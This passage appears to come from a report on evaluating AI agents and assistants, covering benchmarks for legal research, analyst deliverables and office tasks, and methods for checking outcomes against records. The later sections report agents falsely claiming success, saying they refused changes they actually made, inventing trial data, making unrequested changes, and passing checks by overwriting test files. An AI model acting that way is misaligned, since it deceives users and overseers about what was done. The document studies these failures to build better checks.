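The employee cannot tell the first three cases apart, and a groundedness check cannot distinguish the first from the second. This matters because searches miss a lot of evidence. When Lee and colleagues retrieved ten records per question, they found only 41.3% of the evidence the answers required. A model could often truthfully state that the retrieved records were insufficient even though the company had the answer.

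Benchmarks test the first case with questions that no document answers. *Orbit AI* (2026) has 100 questions about a small simulated workspace, including 20 of this kind, which the system should refuse to answer. In the test by Sun and colleagues, all three search methods handled all 20 correctly. Lee and colleagues' 87 unanswerable questions were harder, probably because some were made by changing one detail of an answerable question, so the records contain something that looks like an answer. With ten records, GPT-5.6 Sol recognised 65.5% as unanswerable and Gemini 3.8 Flash 87.4%.

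Gemini 3.8 Flash still answered fewer questions correctly overall (47.6% against 52.6%), so that result doesn't make it the better assistant. A system that always replied "the sources do not say" would handle every unanswerable question perfectly, so an evaluator also has to count needless refusals, as with GroUSE's paired measures.

Filice, Haramaty and colleagues (2025), in *Generate but Verify*, define two measures that do this. Their systems write an answer and predict whether the retrieved passages support it. If a system predicts that they don't, it withholds the answer and uses a fallback.

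precision = supported answers given / all answers given

recall = supported answers given / questions that the retrieved passages can answer

Suppose an evaluator asks 100 questions. The company's documents answer 90 of them, and the search retrieves the necessary passages for 80. The assistant answers 70 questions, and the passages support 63 of those answers. Its precision is 63/70, or 0.90, and its recall is 63/80, or 0.79. If it had answered only ten questions, all with support, its precision would have been 1.00 and its recall 0.13. Employees are also affected by a third ratio, the share of questions answered in the company's documents for which the assistant gave a supported answer. Here that is 63/90, or 0.70. Unlike recall, this ratio includes the ten questions on which the search failed.

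The fallback needs its own evaluation, and the appropriate measure depends on what it does:

- If the system says "I don't know", the evaluator plots the share of questions it answers against its accuracy on those questions. A stricter threshold usually lowers the first and raises the second.
- If the system answers from the model's memory, the evaluator compares overall accuracy with and without the fallback.
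- If the system passes the question to a larger model, the evaluator plots overall accuracy against the share of questions passed on, because each one costs more.

Filice and colleagues found that checking an answer's support after writing it generally worked better than checking the passages beforehand. In one set of biomedical questions, only half had the necessary passages. Letting Llama 3 70B fall back on memory improved its accuracy on that set by 10.4% with the later check and 7.4% with the earlier one. On two other sets, where about 82% of questions had the passages, this fallback gave most models little or no benefit.

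A general model is unlikely to have seen the company's handbook, so passing the leave question to the personnel department is a better fallback than answering from memory. An evaluator can then measure how many of these questions the department resolves, and how many it should not have received because the handbook already answered them.

### Legal research as a worked case

The 2024 study of legal research tools shows how much a count of false answers can leave out. Magesh and colleagues wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before testing. The set included 80 general research questions, 70 about particular places or times, 30 about simple facts, and 22 that rested on a false premise. The researchers graded the responses by hand. Another grader, using only the written criteria, agreed with 85.4% of the verdicts in a sample of 48 (κ = 0.77).

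An *accurate* response is correct and properly cited, and a *hallucinated* one is incorrect or misgrounded. The remaining responses are *incomplete* because they are refusals, don't address the question or leave key claims uncited.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 17% |

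Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had about the same hallucination rate, but Lexis+ AI answered about two-thirds of questions accurately, compared with about a fifth for Ask Practical Law AI. Ask Practical Law AI often lacked the material it needed because it searched only articles by its publisher's own lawyers, not court decisions and statutes. Excluding incomplete responses, a little under half of its answers were hallucinated, compared with about a fifth for Lexis+ AI.

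A reply that no relevant sources existed counted as correct if the question rested on a false premise, and as incomplete otherwise. The researchers also counted partial answers as correct, so the shares of incomplete responses probably understate how often a lawyer had more to look up.

These results are dated, because the researchers ran their questions between March and May 2024 and the vendors have since released newer products. Newer tools still make mistakes. *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (beSpacific, 2026) reports that in April 2026 a US appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's later tool, CoCounsel, but one case is not enough to estimate an error rate.

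Vals AI's *VLAIR*, a study of legal AI products, has newer figures for other tools. In July 2025, Vals AI put 200 questions from law firms to three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), to ChatGPT and to practising lawyers who could not use generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who had written them. Accuracy made up 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and clarity and fitness to share with a client 10%. The AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers 69%. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* pointed out that the market leaders were absent, so the results do not show whether the tools in the 2024 study improved.

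The scoring rules affected the comparison with lawyers. Vals AI suggests that the lawyers lost marks because their shorter answers left out parts of the reference answer. The scores don't show whether those parts mattered to a client, which is a question about success criteria. The graders also gave partial credit to some replies that explained why a product could not find the answer, which would generally have counted as incomplete in the 2024 study. Scores were 14 points lower on average on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, which suggests that a similar weakness could affect questions about leave in a company with several offices.

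### Time to a usable answer

The products in the Vals AI study were also much faster than the lawyers. According to an article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, the lawyers took 25 minutes, the legal products under five, and ChatGPT almost no time. But a lawyer who gets an answer in seconds still has to read the cited cases before relying on it.

Studies of users have the same problem. In *Talk2X* (2025), people who used a chatbot to find a dataset that interested them took about half as long as those who used the website's own search. The task had no single right answer, so the times measure how soon people stopped looking, not how good their choices were. *A survey* (2026) timed staff in five departments as they looked for answers both in 2,300 pages of a company wiki and through a chatbot. The chatbot cut the time by about 90% when the answer was spread over several pages, and by 95.5%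 when staff also had to do a calculation. These times do not show whether the answers were right, and the comparison would favour the chatbot if staff had already looked up the same answers on the wiki.

*Connecting the Dots* (2026) found that readers who had AI-generated links between the parts of a document gave better answers to questions about it, but did not finish significantly faster (p = 0.32). They may have found the details sooner and spent the time they saved on double-checking. A useful study would therefore time employees until they have a correct answer they are willing to act on.

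Dillon and Jaffe (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, point out that laboratory tasks also differ from ordinary work because participants are asked to concentrate on one job with a tool that suits it. Their six-month experiment gave half of 7,137 workers an AI tool for email, documents and meetings. This setting is much more realistic, but the experiment studied changes in how people worked, not whether they got their questions answered.

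Search logs are cheaper than any of these studies, but they can mislead, because a user may leave without clicking whether or not the search succeeded. In *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* (2009), Jane Li, Scott Huffman and Akihito Tokuda examined searches without a click, which search engines had long treated as failures, and found that the results page itself could have met the user's need in a significant share of them. An employee who reads the right leave rule at the top of the page has no reason to open the handbook. If she instead gives up and decides to phone the personnel department, the log looks the same.

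## Analyst tools: when a deliverable can be used

An analyst tool has to deliver a work product, such as a spreadsheet, memo or financial model, and the task is complete when other people can use that product for its purpose. An employee who looks up a leave rule needs only the right rule, but a manager who asks why revenue fell must present the explanation to her board, and a colleague may want to reuse the figures next quarter.

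A deliverable must meet broader criteria than a single answer. Its figures must be right and come from the right sources, its calculations must be sound, and if it has several files, they must agree with each other. It must also help with the decision at hand, state any caveats that could change that decision, and be in a form that a colleague can use without fixing it first.

### Splitting the fall into price, volume and mix

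Suppose the manager's company sells a standard and a premium product, and the board is considering cutting the premium product's price. The manager asks why third-quarter revenue was lower than a year earlier, and wants a spreadsheet and a one-page memo.

A memo is fully grounded if it repeats the quarterly report's figures, a fall of $4 million, $3 million of it in the northern region. But the board already has the report, and the memo contains nothing relevant to the premium price, even though the sales records allow a better answer.

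| | Units last year | Price last year | Revenue last year | Units this year | Price this year | Revenue this year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 125,000 | $100 | $12.5m | 125,000 | $92 | $11.5m |
| Premium | 125,000 | $300 | $37.5m | 115,000 | $300 | $34.5m |
| Total | 250,000 | $200 (average) | $50.0m | 240,000 | $191.67 (average) | $46.0m |

An analyst can split the $4 million fall into three effects:

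- *Volume* is the change in total units, valued at last year's average price. The company sold 10,000 fewer units, and at $200 each the effect is −$2 million.
- *Mix* is the effect of selling a different combination of products. At last year's prices, this year's units would have brought in $47 million. The same number of units at last year's average price would have brought in $48 million, so the effect is −$1 million.
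- *Price* is the change in each product's price, multiplied by this year's units. The standard price fell by $8 on 125,000 units, so the effect is −$1 million.

If q and p are a product's units and price, Q is total units, P is the average price, and 0 and 1 stand for last year and this year, then:

volume = (Q₁ − Q₀) × P₀

mix = Σ q₁p₀ − Q₁ × P₀

price = Σ q₁(p₁ − p₀)

The three always add up to the change in revenue.

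Here, the changes in volume and mix both come from the 10,000 premium units that the company no longer sells. At $300 each, those units come to $3 million, which matches the fall in the northern region. This calculation shows where the loss occurred, but not why. If the contract records show that two northern customers left because their deliveries kept arriving late, lowering the premium price would not solve the problem.

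Other splits are also valid. An analyst who measures volume separately for each product gets −$3 million for volume, −$1 million for price and no mix effect. A grader should accept either version if the file states the method.

None of the three effects appears in any source document, so a groundedness checker that counts arithmetic as unsupported, as RAGAS did, could give the analysis a lower score.

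### A rubric for the revenue question

| | Success criterion | Checked by | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both files open, and a colleague can edit them | Program | Gate |
| 2 | Units, prices and revenue match the sales records for the right quarters | Program | Gate |
| 3 | The effects follow from those figures by a stated method and add up to −$4 million | Program | Gate |
| 4 | The memo and the spreadsheet give the same figures | Program | Gate |
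| 5 | The memo gives the cause of the lost premium sales and cites the contract records | Source check | 35 |
| 6 | The memo answers the board's question about the premium price | Judgement | 35 |
| 7 | The spreadsheet calculates the effects with formulas | Program | 15 |
| 8 | The memo warns that standard sales might have fallen without the discount | Judgement | 15 |

A product passes if it clears the gates and earns at least 80 points. The memo that repeats the quarterly report fails the third criterion because it contains no split. A memo that gives a correct split without a cause or advice clears the gates but earns at most 30 points.

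The eighth criterion matters because the board could easily, and wrongly, conclude from the standard product that discounts do nothing. Its sales did not rise when its price fell by 8%, but they might have dropped at the old price, and no one can tell from the records whether they would have.

A spreadsheet with typed-in results instead of formulas can pass with 85 points because the board needs this split only once. If the finance department planned to update the file every quarter, a spreadsheet without formulas should fail regardless of its score.

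### Counting the repair work

A count of the requirements met leaves out the work a colleague must do to repair a damaged file. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes that work in the score. A team at Baidu published the benchmark in July 2026. It has 100 office tasks that took people 2.3 hours on average. The agent must edit or produce documents, slides and spreadsheets, and programs grade the resulting files.

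An agent can earn points only if each file is usable, meaning that it has the right format, opens normally, remains editable and has no severe damage to its content or layout. The agent then earns 1, 3 or 5 points for each requirement it met, depending on how much work the requirement takes. It loses 1, 3 or 5 points for each unintended change, depending on how hard the damage is to repair. Unintended changes include altering text that should have stayed the same and turning editable content into a picture.

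score = max(0, points earned − points deducted) / points available

Suppose a task is worth 20 points. An agent that earns 14 would score 70%. If it also deletes a section (−5) and disrupts the layout (−3), it scores 6/20, or 30%.

| | Average score | Cost per task | Hours per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.8% | $6.86 | 2.32 |
| GLM-5.2 | 17.9% | $1.48 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 17.5% | $0.22 | 0.19 |
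| Kimi K2.6 | 17.0% | $0.77 | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.5% | $0.61 | 0.18 |
| MiniMax M3 | 13.8% | $1.76 | 2.28 |

The models were cheaper than people, and most were much faster, but their files were worse. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax M3 scored zero on about half the tasks. Weighting tasks by the human hours they took moved Qwen3.7-Plus ahead of GLM-5.2 in the ranking.

The human result suggests that the scoring is harsher than an employer would be. For 29% of tasks, even the best-scoring human file got zero, although at least two people did each task and a senior expert sent back any file that fell short. Either the experts missed serious damage, which is possible because they could not check every detail, or the programs reject files that people would accept. The scores are therefore better for comparing systems than for estimating how many files an office could use.

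Grading by program also limits what the benchmark covers. Zhou and colleagues removed subjective requirements that nobody could evaluate reliably, so the benchmark has no criterion like "the memo must answer the board's question."

### What bankers would send

Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026) included such judgements in *BankerToolBench*. They worked with 502 current and former investment bankers to build 100 tasks of the kind that senior bankers give to junior ones. A task might call for a financial model in Excel, a slide deck and a memo. Bankers take five hours on average to complete one. The rubrics average 150 yes-or-no criteria, each worth 1, 3, 5 or 10 points by importance. The criteria fall into six categories: technical correctness, readiness for clients, following instructions, transparency, internal consistency, and risk and compliance.

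GPT-5.4, the best of the nine models tested, met a little over half of the criteria. Separately from the rubrics, bankers rated how close the models' files were to something they would send to their superiors. The researchers used these ratings to find the rubric score at which a file would typically need only light edits. The table shows how GPT-5.4 did against several standards.

| Standard | GPT-5.4 |
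|---|---|
| Rubric score that suggests light edits at most | 16% of tasks |
| The same score in all three attempts | 13% of tasks |
| Every critical criterion met | 2% of tasks |
| Rated ready to send without changes | 0% of rated files |

The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready* reports that more than half of the bankers would still use the output as a starting point. A draft can be useful even if it doesn't complete the task, so an evaluator could report useful drafts as a separate category.

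Some of the worst faults were not visible on the page. In one task, the user wanted a model of a merger between two software companies, Datadog and PagerDuty, under three ways of paying for it. GPT-5.4 did the calculations in a separate program and pasted only the results into the spreadsheet, so changing the purchase price would have changed nothing else. The file scored 22 out of 100. Claude Opus 4.6's files looked promising, and it ranked first on readiness for clients, but most of the key values in its financial models were also typed in as fixed numbers.

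Other files contradicted themselves or misused correct figures. One slide deck gave a company's annual revenue as $189.5 billion in one place and $201.0 billion in another. In another merger model, the agent added $75 million of cost savings to revenue instead of subtracting it from expenses. A grader has to recalculate figures to catch that kind of error. Recalculation was the most common kind of check that *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) identified in a sample of these rubrics.

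Newer models probably do better. LLM Stats' *BankerToolBench* page lists one later result, a score of 0.761 for MiniMax M3. If that is the same rubric score, it is well above GPT-5.4's, but it does not measure how many of the model's files a banker would send.

The company Mercor reports a much higher figure for banking work on its APEX-Agents benchmark. In its *Best AI models for investment banking analyst agents*, Gemini 3.7 Flash completes 71.3% of the banking tasks. The model is newer than the ones Lau and colleagues tested, but the APEX-Agents tasks are also smaller. Lau and colleagues report that these tasks take people 1.4 hours on average, that only 17% require a file, and that most rubrics have fewer than three criteria.

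### Where scores stand on other analyst benchmarks

AA-AnalystAgent tests one part of an analyst's job, getting the right number. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-AnalystAgent* (2026) describes 80 questions about real spreadsheets and documents, on subjects such as health spending and trade. Each model answers every question five times, and the main score, pass^5, is the share of questions it gets right all five times. If a model gets a question right only some of the time, the user still has to check its answer, which is the work they hoped to avoid.

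Claude Opus 5 was the best model at the benchmark's launch in August 2026, with a score of 54%. GPT-6.2 Astra now leads with 62.5%, or 50 of the 80 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark* page. Inkling 2 Mini gets 91.3% of the questions right at least once in five attempts, but 71.0% on an average attempt.

Artificial Analysis also classified 1,567 failed attempts by ten models. In 57% of them, the model settled early on a wrong source or interpretation and kept to it. In the revenue example, a tool might assume that "quarter" means the calendar quarter rather than the company's financial quarter. All the figures could then match the sales records and all the calculations could be correct, but the board would get revenue for the wrong three months.

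AA-Briefcase comes closer to testing a whole job. Its 91 tasks belong to four simulated projects that last several weeks, and the agent must find what it needs among hundreds of emails, chat messages, transcripts and data files. The grading combines a rubric of yes-or-no criteria, a comparison with another model's analysis, and a comparison of presentation.

Artificial Analysis's *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) reported in June that Claude Fable 5 had the highest rubric score but met every criterion on only 3% of tasks. Weaker models often missed relevant files or delivered something unusable, while stronger ones more often overlooked a requirement. The strongest group of models met about 55% of the criteria that depended only on the instructions, but about 40% of those that depended on five or more files.

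Newer models have since overtaken Claude Fable 5. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* leaderboard ranks Claude Sonnet 5.5 first with a rating of 1811, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 1796 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 1781. These are Elo ratings, which rank models by which other models they beat. They show that the newer models produce better work than the older ones, but don't measure what share of tasks they complete.

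The rubric part of AA-Briefcase also doesn't test groundedness. The judge sees the agent's files but never the documents they cite, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* instructs it to assess only whether citations are present, specific and well formed. The judge can still catch a wrong figure if the rubric gives the correct one, but an invented detail with a convincing citation could pass. Harvey LAB-AA, a legal benchmark, checks the work against its sources and gives no credit if it contains a material hallucination.

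In GDP.pdf, a model writes answers from long professional documents and gets credit for a task only if its answer meets every criterion. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported the GDP.pdf score below in September. The score for building financial models comes from Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026), dated October.

| Benchmark | What the agent delivers | What the score measures | Best score |
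|---|---|---|---|
| Excel Modeling Benchmark | A financial model | Accuracy | 76.7% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| APEX-Agents, banking tasks | Mostly answers without files | Tasks completed | 71.3% (Gemini 3.7 Flash) |
| AA-AnalystAgent | A number | Right in all five attempts | 62.5% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| GDP.pdf | A written answer | Every criterion met | 33.2% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| BankerToolBench | Several linked files | Light edits at most | 16% (GPT-5.4, April 2026) |
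| AA-Briefcase | Reports, slides and spreadsheets | Every criterion met | 3% (Claude Fable 5, June 2026) |

The last two scores are from older models, which explains part of the gap. The standards also differ. A company deciding whether an analyst tool can take over a job should use the benchmark whose product and pass mark are closest to its own, even if another shows higher scores.

### Rubrics and blind preference

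Instead of using a rubric, evaluators can show experts two pieces of work without saying who made them and ask which is better. OpenAI took this approach in GDPval, a 2025 benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals from each field compared the models' work with that of a human expert. On 220 tasks, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. Gizmodo reported that it was especially strong on formatting and slide layout.

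People's preferences can reflect qualities that nobody thought to write down. Lau and colleagues found that different bankers noticed different flaws in the same file, which is one reason their rubrics grew to more than 100 criteria. Even a rubric that long can omit what matters most to a particular client.

But experts who compare two files may not test either of them. Someone who reads the Datadog model without changing an input will not discover that it is frozen, and the better-looking of two memos may contain the wrong number. A win rate of 47.6% also does not mean that the client could use 47.6% of the files, because an unusable file can win or tie against another unusable file.

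Ratings that compare models only with each other measure completion even less directly. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* uses the GDPval tasks but replaces the experts with a panel of model judges. Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest rating at 1866, followed by Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856, but the margins of error are about 26 points, so there is no clear leader. On the usual Elo scale, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of comparisons, whether the files are excellent or poor.

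BankerToolBench avoids this problem by having bankers rate whether a file is good enough to send, not whether it is better than another. An evaluator can combine the two methods in the same way, using a rubric for everything a program or source check can verify, then asking experts who have not seen the rubric whether they would use the file. If the experts reject files that pass the rubric, the rubric lacks a criterion. If they accept files that fail it, either a criterion is too strict or the experts have missed a fault, and someone should open the file to find out which.

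### When to leave an analysis unfinished

An analyst tool sometimes lacks the data for part of a deliverable. In one BankerToolBench task, the user wanted a table comparing several drugs, including eblasakimab, with footnotes citing trials and filings. GPT-5.4 searched for filings by eblasakimab's developer, found none, and filled the table with invented trial results. It should have completed the other rows, left the eblasakimab results blank and named the missing source.

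AA-Briefcase lets an agent abandon a task if it gives a reason, but its instructions limit this to impossible work. Most gaps in data don't require abandoning the task. If the northern region's unit sales were missing, the tool could not split the whole $4 million fall, but it could split the part from the other regions and tell the manager which records it needs. A rubric should credit this partial answer only if the records really are missing.

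The table sets this kind of work beside customer support and internal search.

| | Customer support | Internal search | Analyst work |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as done | The agent has made the right change and no others, followed policy, and told the customer accurately | The employee has an answer that applies to her and can act on it | A colleague can use the product for the decision without repairing it |
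| Evidence | State check and log of the agent's actions | Reference answer, and a source check using her permissions | Recalculation, comparison with the source data, a test of the files, and expert judgement |
| Costliest error | Changing an account for an impostor | Giving a rule that does not apply to her, with a genuine citation | Putting a wrong figure in a polished file that others rely on |
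| When not completing is right | Policy forbids the change or reserves it for staff | No document has the answer, or only a document closed to her does | Essential data is missing; the tool delivers what the data supports and marks the gap |

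## Checking the outcome instead of the system's report

An evaluator can use payment records, handbooks and spreadsheet formulas to check whether the system completed a task, instead of relying on the system's own report. Almost every run ends with a message, so that report is easy to collect, but it is the weakest evidence.

### Five kinds of evidence

The table ranks the evidence that an agent has refunded the customer whom the shop charged twice, from weakest to strongest.

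| Evidence | In the double-charge case | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Closing message | The agent writes that it has refunded $84 | The agent may never have tried |
| Log of actions | The agent called the refund tool, which returned "accepted" | The refund may fail later or belong to another order |
| Delivered file | A receipt gives the right name and amount | The payment system may hold no such refund |
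| Final records | The payment database shows one refund of $84 to the original card | The card company may reject it |
| Confirmation by an independent party | The customer's bank statement shows the $84 | The agent may have skipped the identity check |

The file ranks in the middle because it may only describe the outcome, as a receipt describes a refund. But when the user asked for the file itself, as the manager did with the revenue analysis, the file is the outcome. A colleague who opens it and changes an input can be the independent party.

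A log shows what the agent attempted, which may differ from what happened. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit security holes in websites. One check searched the database log for a command that makes the database pause. An agent could pass by putting the command anywhere in its query, even if the database never ran it. This flaw inflated scores by about 33 percentage points.

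Final records need careful reading too. *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of office work, describes a run in which everything the user could see was correct and the only error was the data type of one stored field. In a similar hypothetical case, an agent saves a refund as text instead of a number. A person who reads "84.00" sees nothing wrong, but a program that adds up the day's refunds may skip it.

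A model can also say it refused to make a change that it actually made. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) ran nine models on simulated business software and compared the whole database before and after each run. One task required the agent to stop until a board had approved a change. In some runs, models from one family said they had refused, but the database showed that they had made the change.

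Even with stronger evidence, an evaluator still needs the log to detect corrupt success, such as a refund made without the identity check.

### How often agents falsely report success

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) measured false success in 9,876 public runs of τ²-bench by eight models. The benchmark's checks had passed 8,146 runs and failed 1,730. Advani sorted the failed runs by searching their closing messages for success phrases, such as "successfully" or "has been", and failure phrases, such as "I cannot". A run counted as a false success if its message contained only success phrases, an honest failure if it contained only failure phrases, and ambiguous if it contained both or neither.

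| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telephone company | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

These percentages are shares of the failures. Of all runs, 616 (6%) were false successes. The share of failures that were false successes also varied by model, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen3-Max-Thinking's written reasoning tended to contain arguments that the action should have worked instead of checks on whether it had.

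The telephone company's customers carry out some steps themselves and can see whether their phones work. Advani suggests that this independent check may discourage false claims of success. The idea is plausible, but the evidence comes from one domain with only 15 false successes, and that domain differs from the others in many ways.

The second part of the study used AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated email, payment, shopping and music apps. AppWorld agents end a task by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, so Advani did not need text patterns to identify what they reported. In 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status, the agent had written "success".

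That figure depends on which runs Advani selected. Two of the four agent designs never wrote "fail", so the study left them out. It also left out 1,042 runs in which the remaining two designs stopped without writing a status. If all of those runs failed, the share of failures with a false report would be about 49%. The AppWorld models (GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder) are also old, so neither percentage is a good estimate for current agents.

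### Detecting false success from a transcript

Companies often ask a model judge to read a transcript and decide whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested this approach using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that the judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true success. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

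Five model judges read τ²-bench transcripts under five sets of instructions, including a checklist and a version without the closing message. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, at 0.640, without the closing message. Three of the judges also received the full task specification with the expected actions, and none scored above 0.632.

A much simpler program scored 0.83 on tasks outside its training data. It counts words and word pairs in the closing message and learns from labelled runs which ones tend to accompany false success. The judges seemed to treat confident wording as evidence of completion. They rated runs with words such as "successfully" as more complete than runs in which the agent admitted failure, although both kinds of run had failed.

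Advani reports an even wider gap on AppWorld, where the best judge scored 0.54 and a program that looks at the sequence of actions scored 0.95. This comparison is unfair to the judges because they had to say whether the agent had completed the task, but the agent failed in every run and either falsely claimed success or admitted the failure. A judge that correctly rejected every run with equal confidence would score 0.5.

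Another comparison in the study has a similar problem. If a human reviewed the 10% of τ²-bench runs that each detector rated most suspicious, they would find 72% of false successes with the word-based program and 13% with the best judge. But the two detectors were tested on different samples, and the reported error rates imply that false successes made up about 7% of the program's sample and 45% of the judge's. Even a perfect detector that flagged 10% of the runs in the judge's sample could have found only 22% of the false successes. AUROC does not depend on this proportion, so the fairer comparison is the program's AUROC of 0.83 against the judge's 0.64.

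Even that result has limits:

- *The labels came from text patterns.* The program learned from the same closing messages that determined the labels. A human agreed with 91.5% of a sample of 200 labels, and a version trained without the closing messages did almost as well in a less strict test, so the overlap probably explains only part of the program's advantage.
- *Some verdicts may be wrong.* τ²-bench sometimes fails successful runs, as the expert review described earlier found, so some of the agents in Advani's count may have been telling the truth.
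- *The program depends on vocabulary.* When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, AUROC fell to about 0.7.
- *Several judges are old.* They include GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3, and newer models may do better.

Half of the runs that the program ranked in the most suspicious 10% were false alarms. The program is therefore useful for choosing which runs to check against the records, but not for deciding whether an agent succeeded.

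### Overstated reports by coding agents

Coding agents now work for long periods without supervision, and a developer may read only the final report. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected claims from such reports in real sessions. In each case, a user had challenged the claim and the agent had then admitted it was wrong or unsupported. Of the 339 claims they could classify, 235 (69.3%) overstated what the work had achieved.

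These claims took three main forms:

- *Part of the task was unfinished (110 claims).* An agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done". But it had sent the changes to the wrong repository, so the pull request the user wanted to update had not changed.
- *The work failed under a condition it should have handled (71 claims).* An agent raised a search limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see all the findings. The web page still asked for only 100.
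- *An intermediate step stood in for the outcome (56 claims).* A plugin started in 19 milliseconds in a test with a stand-in for the real program. The agent told the user that it should start normally, but it hung on the next attempt.

All three agents had done real work, so their logs could look convincing. To catch the errors, an evaluator would have to inspect the pull request, search from the web page and start the plugin in the real program.

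The 69.3% is a share of claims already known to be faulty, so it does not measure how often agents overstate success. To estimate how common faulty reports are, Yang and colleagues annotated a separate sample of 435 reports and found at least one false or unsupported claim of any kind in 162 (37.2%). The sessions came from public repositories whose developers had chosen to share their logs, so the rate may differ inside companies.

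The researchers also built a detector in which GPT-6 Astra compares each claim in a report with the record of the work that preceded it. The detector found 87.0% of the faulty claims, and 90.9% of the claims it flagged were faulty. When the model had the same records but was only asked in general terms to find unfaithful claims, it found 59.7%, and 78.8% of the claims it flagged were faulty. Checking single claims is a different task from Advani's, but the result suggests that a current model can catch many false reports if it is told to compare each claim with the evidence.

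Agents' checks of their own work can be just as unreliable as their reports. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran Kimi K3 on 63 hard command-line tasks in a harness called openJiuwen, and it failed 45. In 35 of those failures the agent finished with a report, and each time it claimed to have verified every requirement. Even if it made the same claim in all 18 successful runs, the claim was false in 35 of 53 cases, or 66%. The result covers only one model in one harness.

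The agents could not see the grader's tests, so they had to write their own. In one task, the agent had to design a game console whose video output matched a reference exactly. The agent compared frame 40 of its design's output with frame 60 of its own model of the console, found no differences and reported a perfect match. The harness then prompted it to check every requirement again, and it repeated the comparison. In the grader's test, 123 of 61,440 pixels were wrong.

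### Writing a state check

A state check avoids this problem because the evaluator, not the agent, decides what to compare. The evaluator could write the check for the double charge as follows.

1. Copy all the records before the run, including those of other customers.
2. Write the goal conditions. There must be exactly one refund for the duplicate payment, its amount must be the number 84.00, and it must go to the original card. Zhu and colleagues advise including every final state that a successful agent could reach. If the shop does not mind which of the two payments the agent refunds, both versions should pass.
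3. List the permitted changes. The agent may add the refund and a note on the customer's case, and the software may update the time of the last change.
4. Once all pending operations have finished, compare the records with the copy, field by field. Any difference outside the list is an unwanted change. The program that Li and colleagues wrote for Thinkingbox lists each field that differs, which helps a developer find the fault.
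5. Keep the answers and the checking program out of the agent's reach. In SWE-Lancer, a coding benchmark, Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could overwrite the test files and score 100% without solving anything. *ClawsBench* (2026) runs the agent under an account that cannot open the task files.
6. Test the check on runs with known verdicts, such as a correct refund, a refund of $48, a correct refund with an extra voucher, and a run in which the agent does nothing.
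7. Restore the records before the next run and confirm that the restoration worked.

The fourth step matters because a tool may accept a request before carrying it out. Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, replayed fixed tool calls against a service that saved changes after a delay of up to a quarter of a second. A check that read the records as soon as the run stopped was wrong in all 150 delayed runs, and one that waited was always right. The researchers created the delays, so the result does not show how common the problem is. They recommend waiting for the operation to finish, cancelling it and confirming the cancellation, or reporting the outcome as unresolved.

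Late changes can also affect the next run. When two runs shared the same records, a change from the first altered the result of the second in 150 of 200 pairs. This never happened when the evaluator waited for pending changes to finish, restored the records and checked them. Without these steps, the attempts are not independent and pass^k can be misleading.

### Checking for changes nobody requested

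*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABENCH, a benchmark that turns the third and fourth steps into a separate measurement. It has 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, each with goal conditions and a list of authorised changes:

unwanted changes = W \ (A ∪ B)

W is the set of changes the agent made, A is the set the user authorised, and B contains routine bookkeeping, such as marking an email as read after answering it. The backslash means "except those in".

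In one task, the user asks the agent to respond to a client's emailed complaint. The only authorised change is a reply to that email. Four of the eleven models tested also added a comment to a related support ticket. They met the goal, because the client received a reply, but failed the check for unwanted changes.

Agents met the goal in 89.2% of the 2,211 runs, and 12.8% of those runs included an unauthorised change. Most of these cases came from ambiguous requests, such as one to forward an email when two emails matched the description. The agent should have asked which one the user meant, and any change it made before asking counted as unauthorised. The ambiguous tasks have no goal conditions, so every run automatically meets the goal. On the 156 clear tasks, the figure was 4.1%, which is a better estimate of how often a completed task includes an unwanted change.

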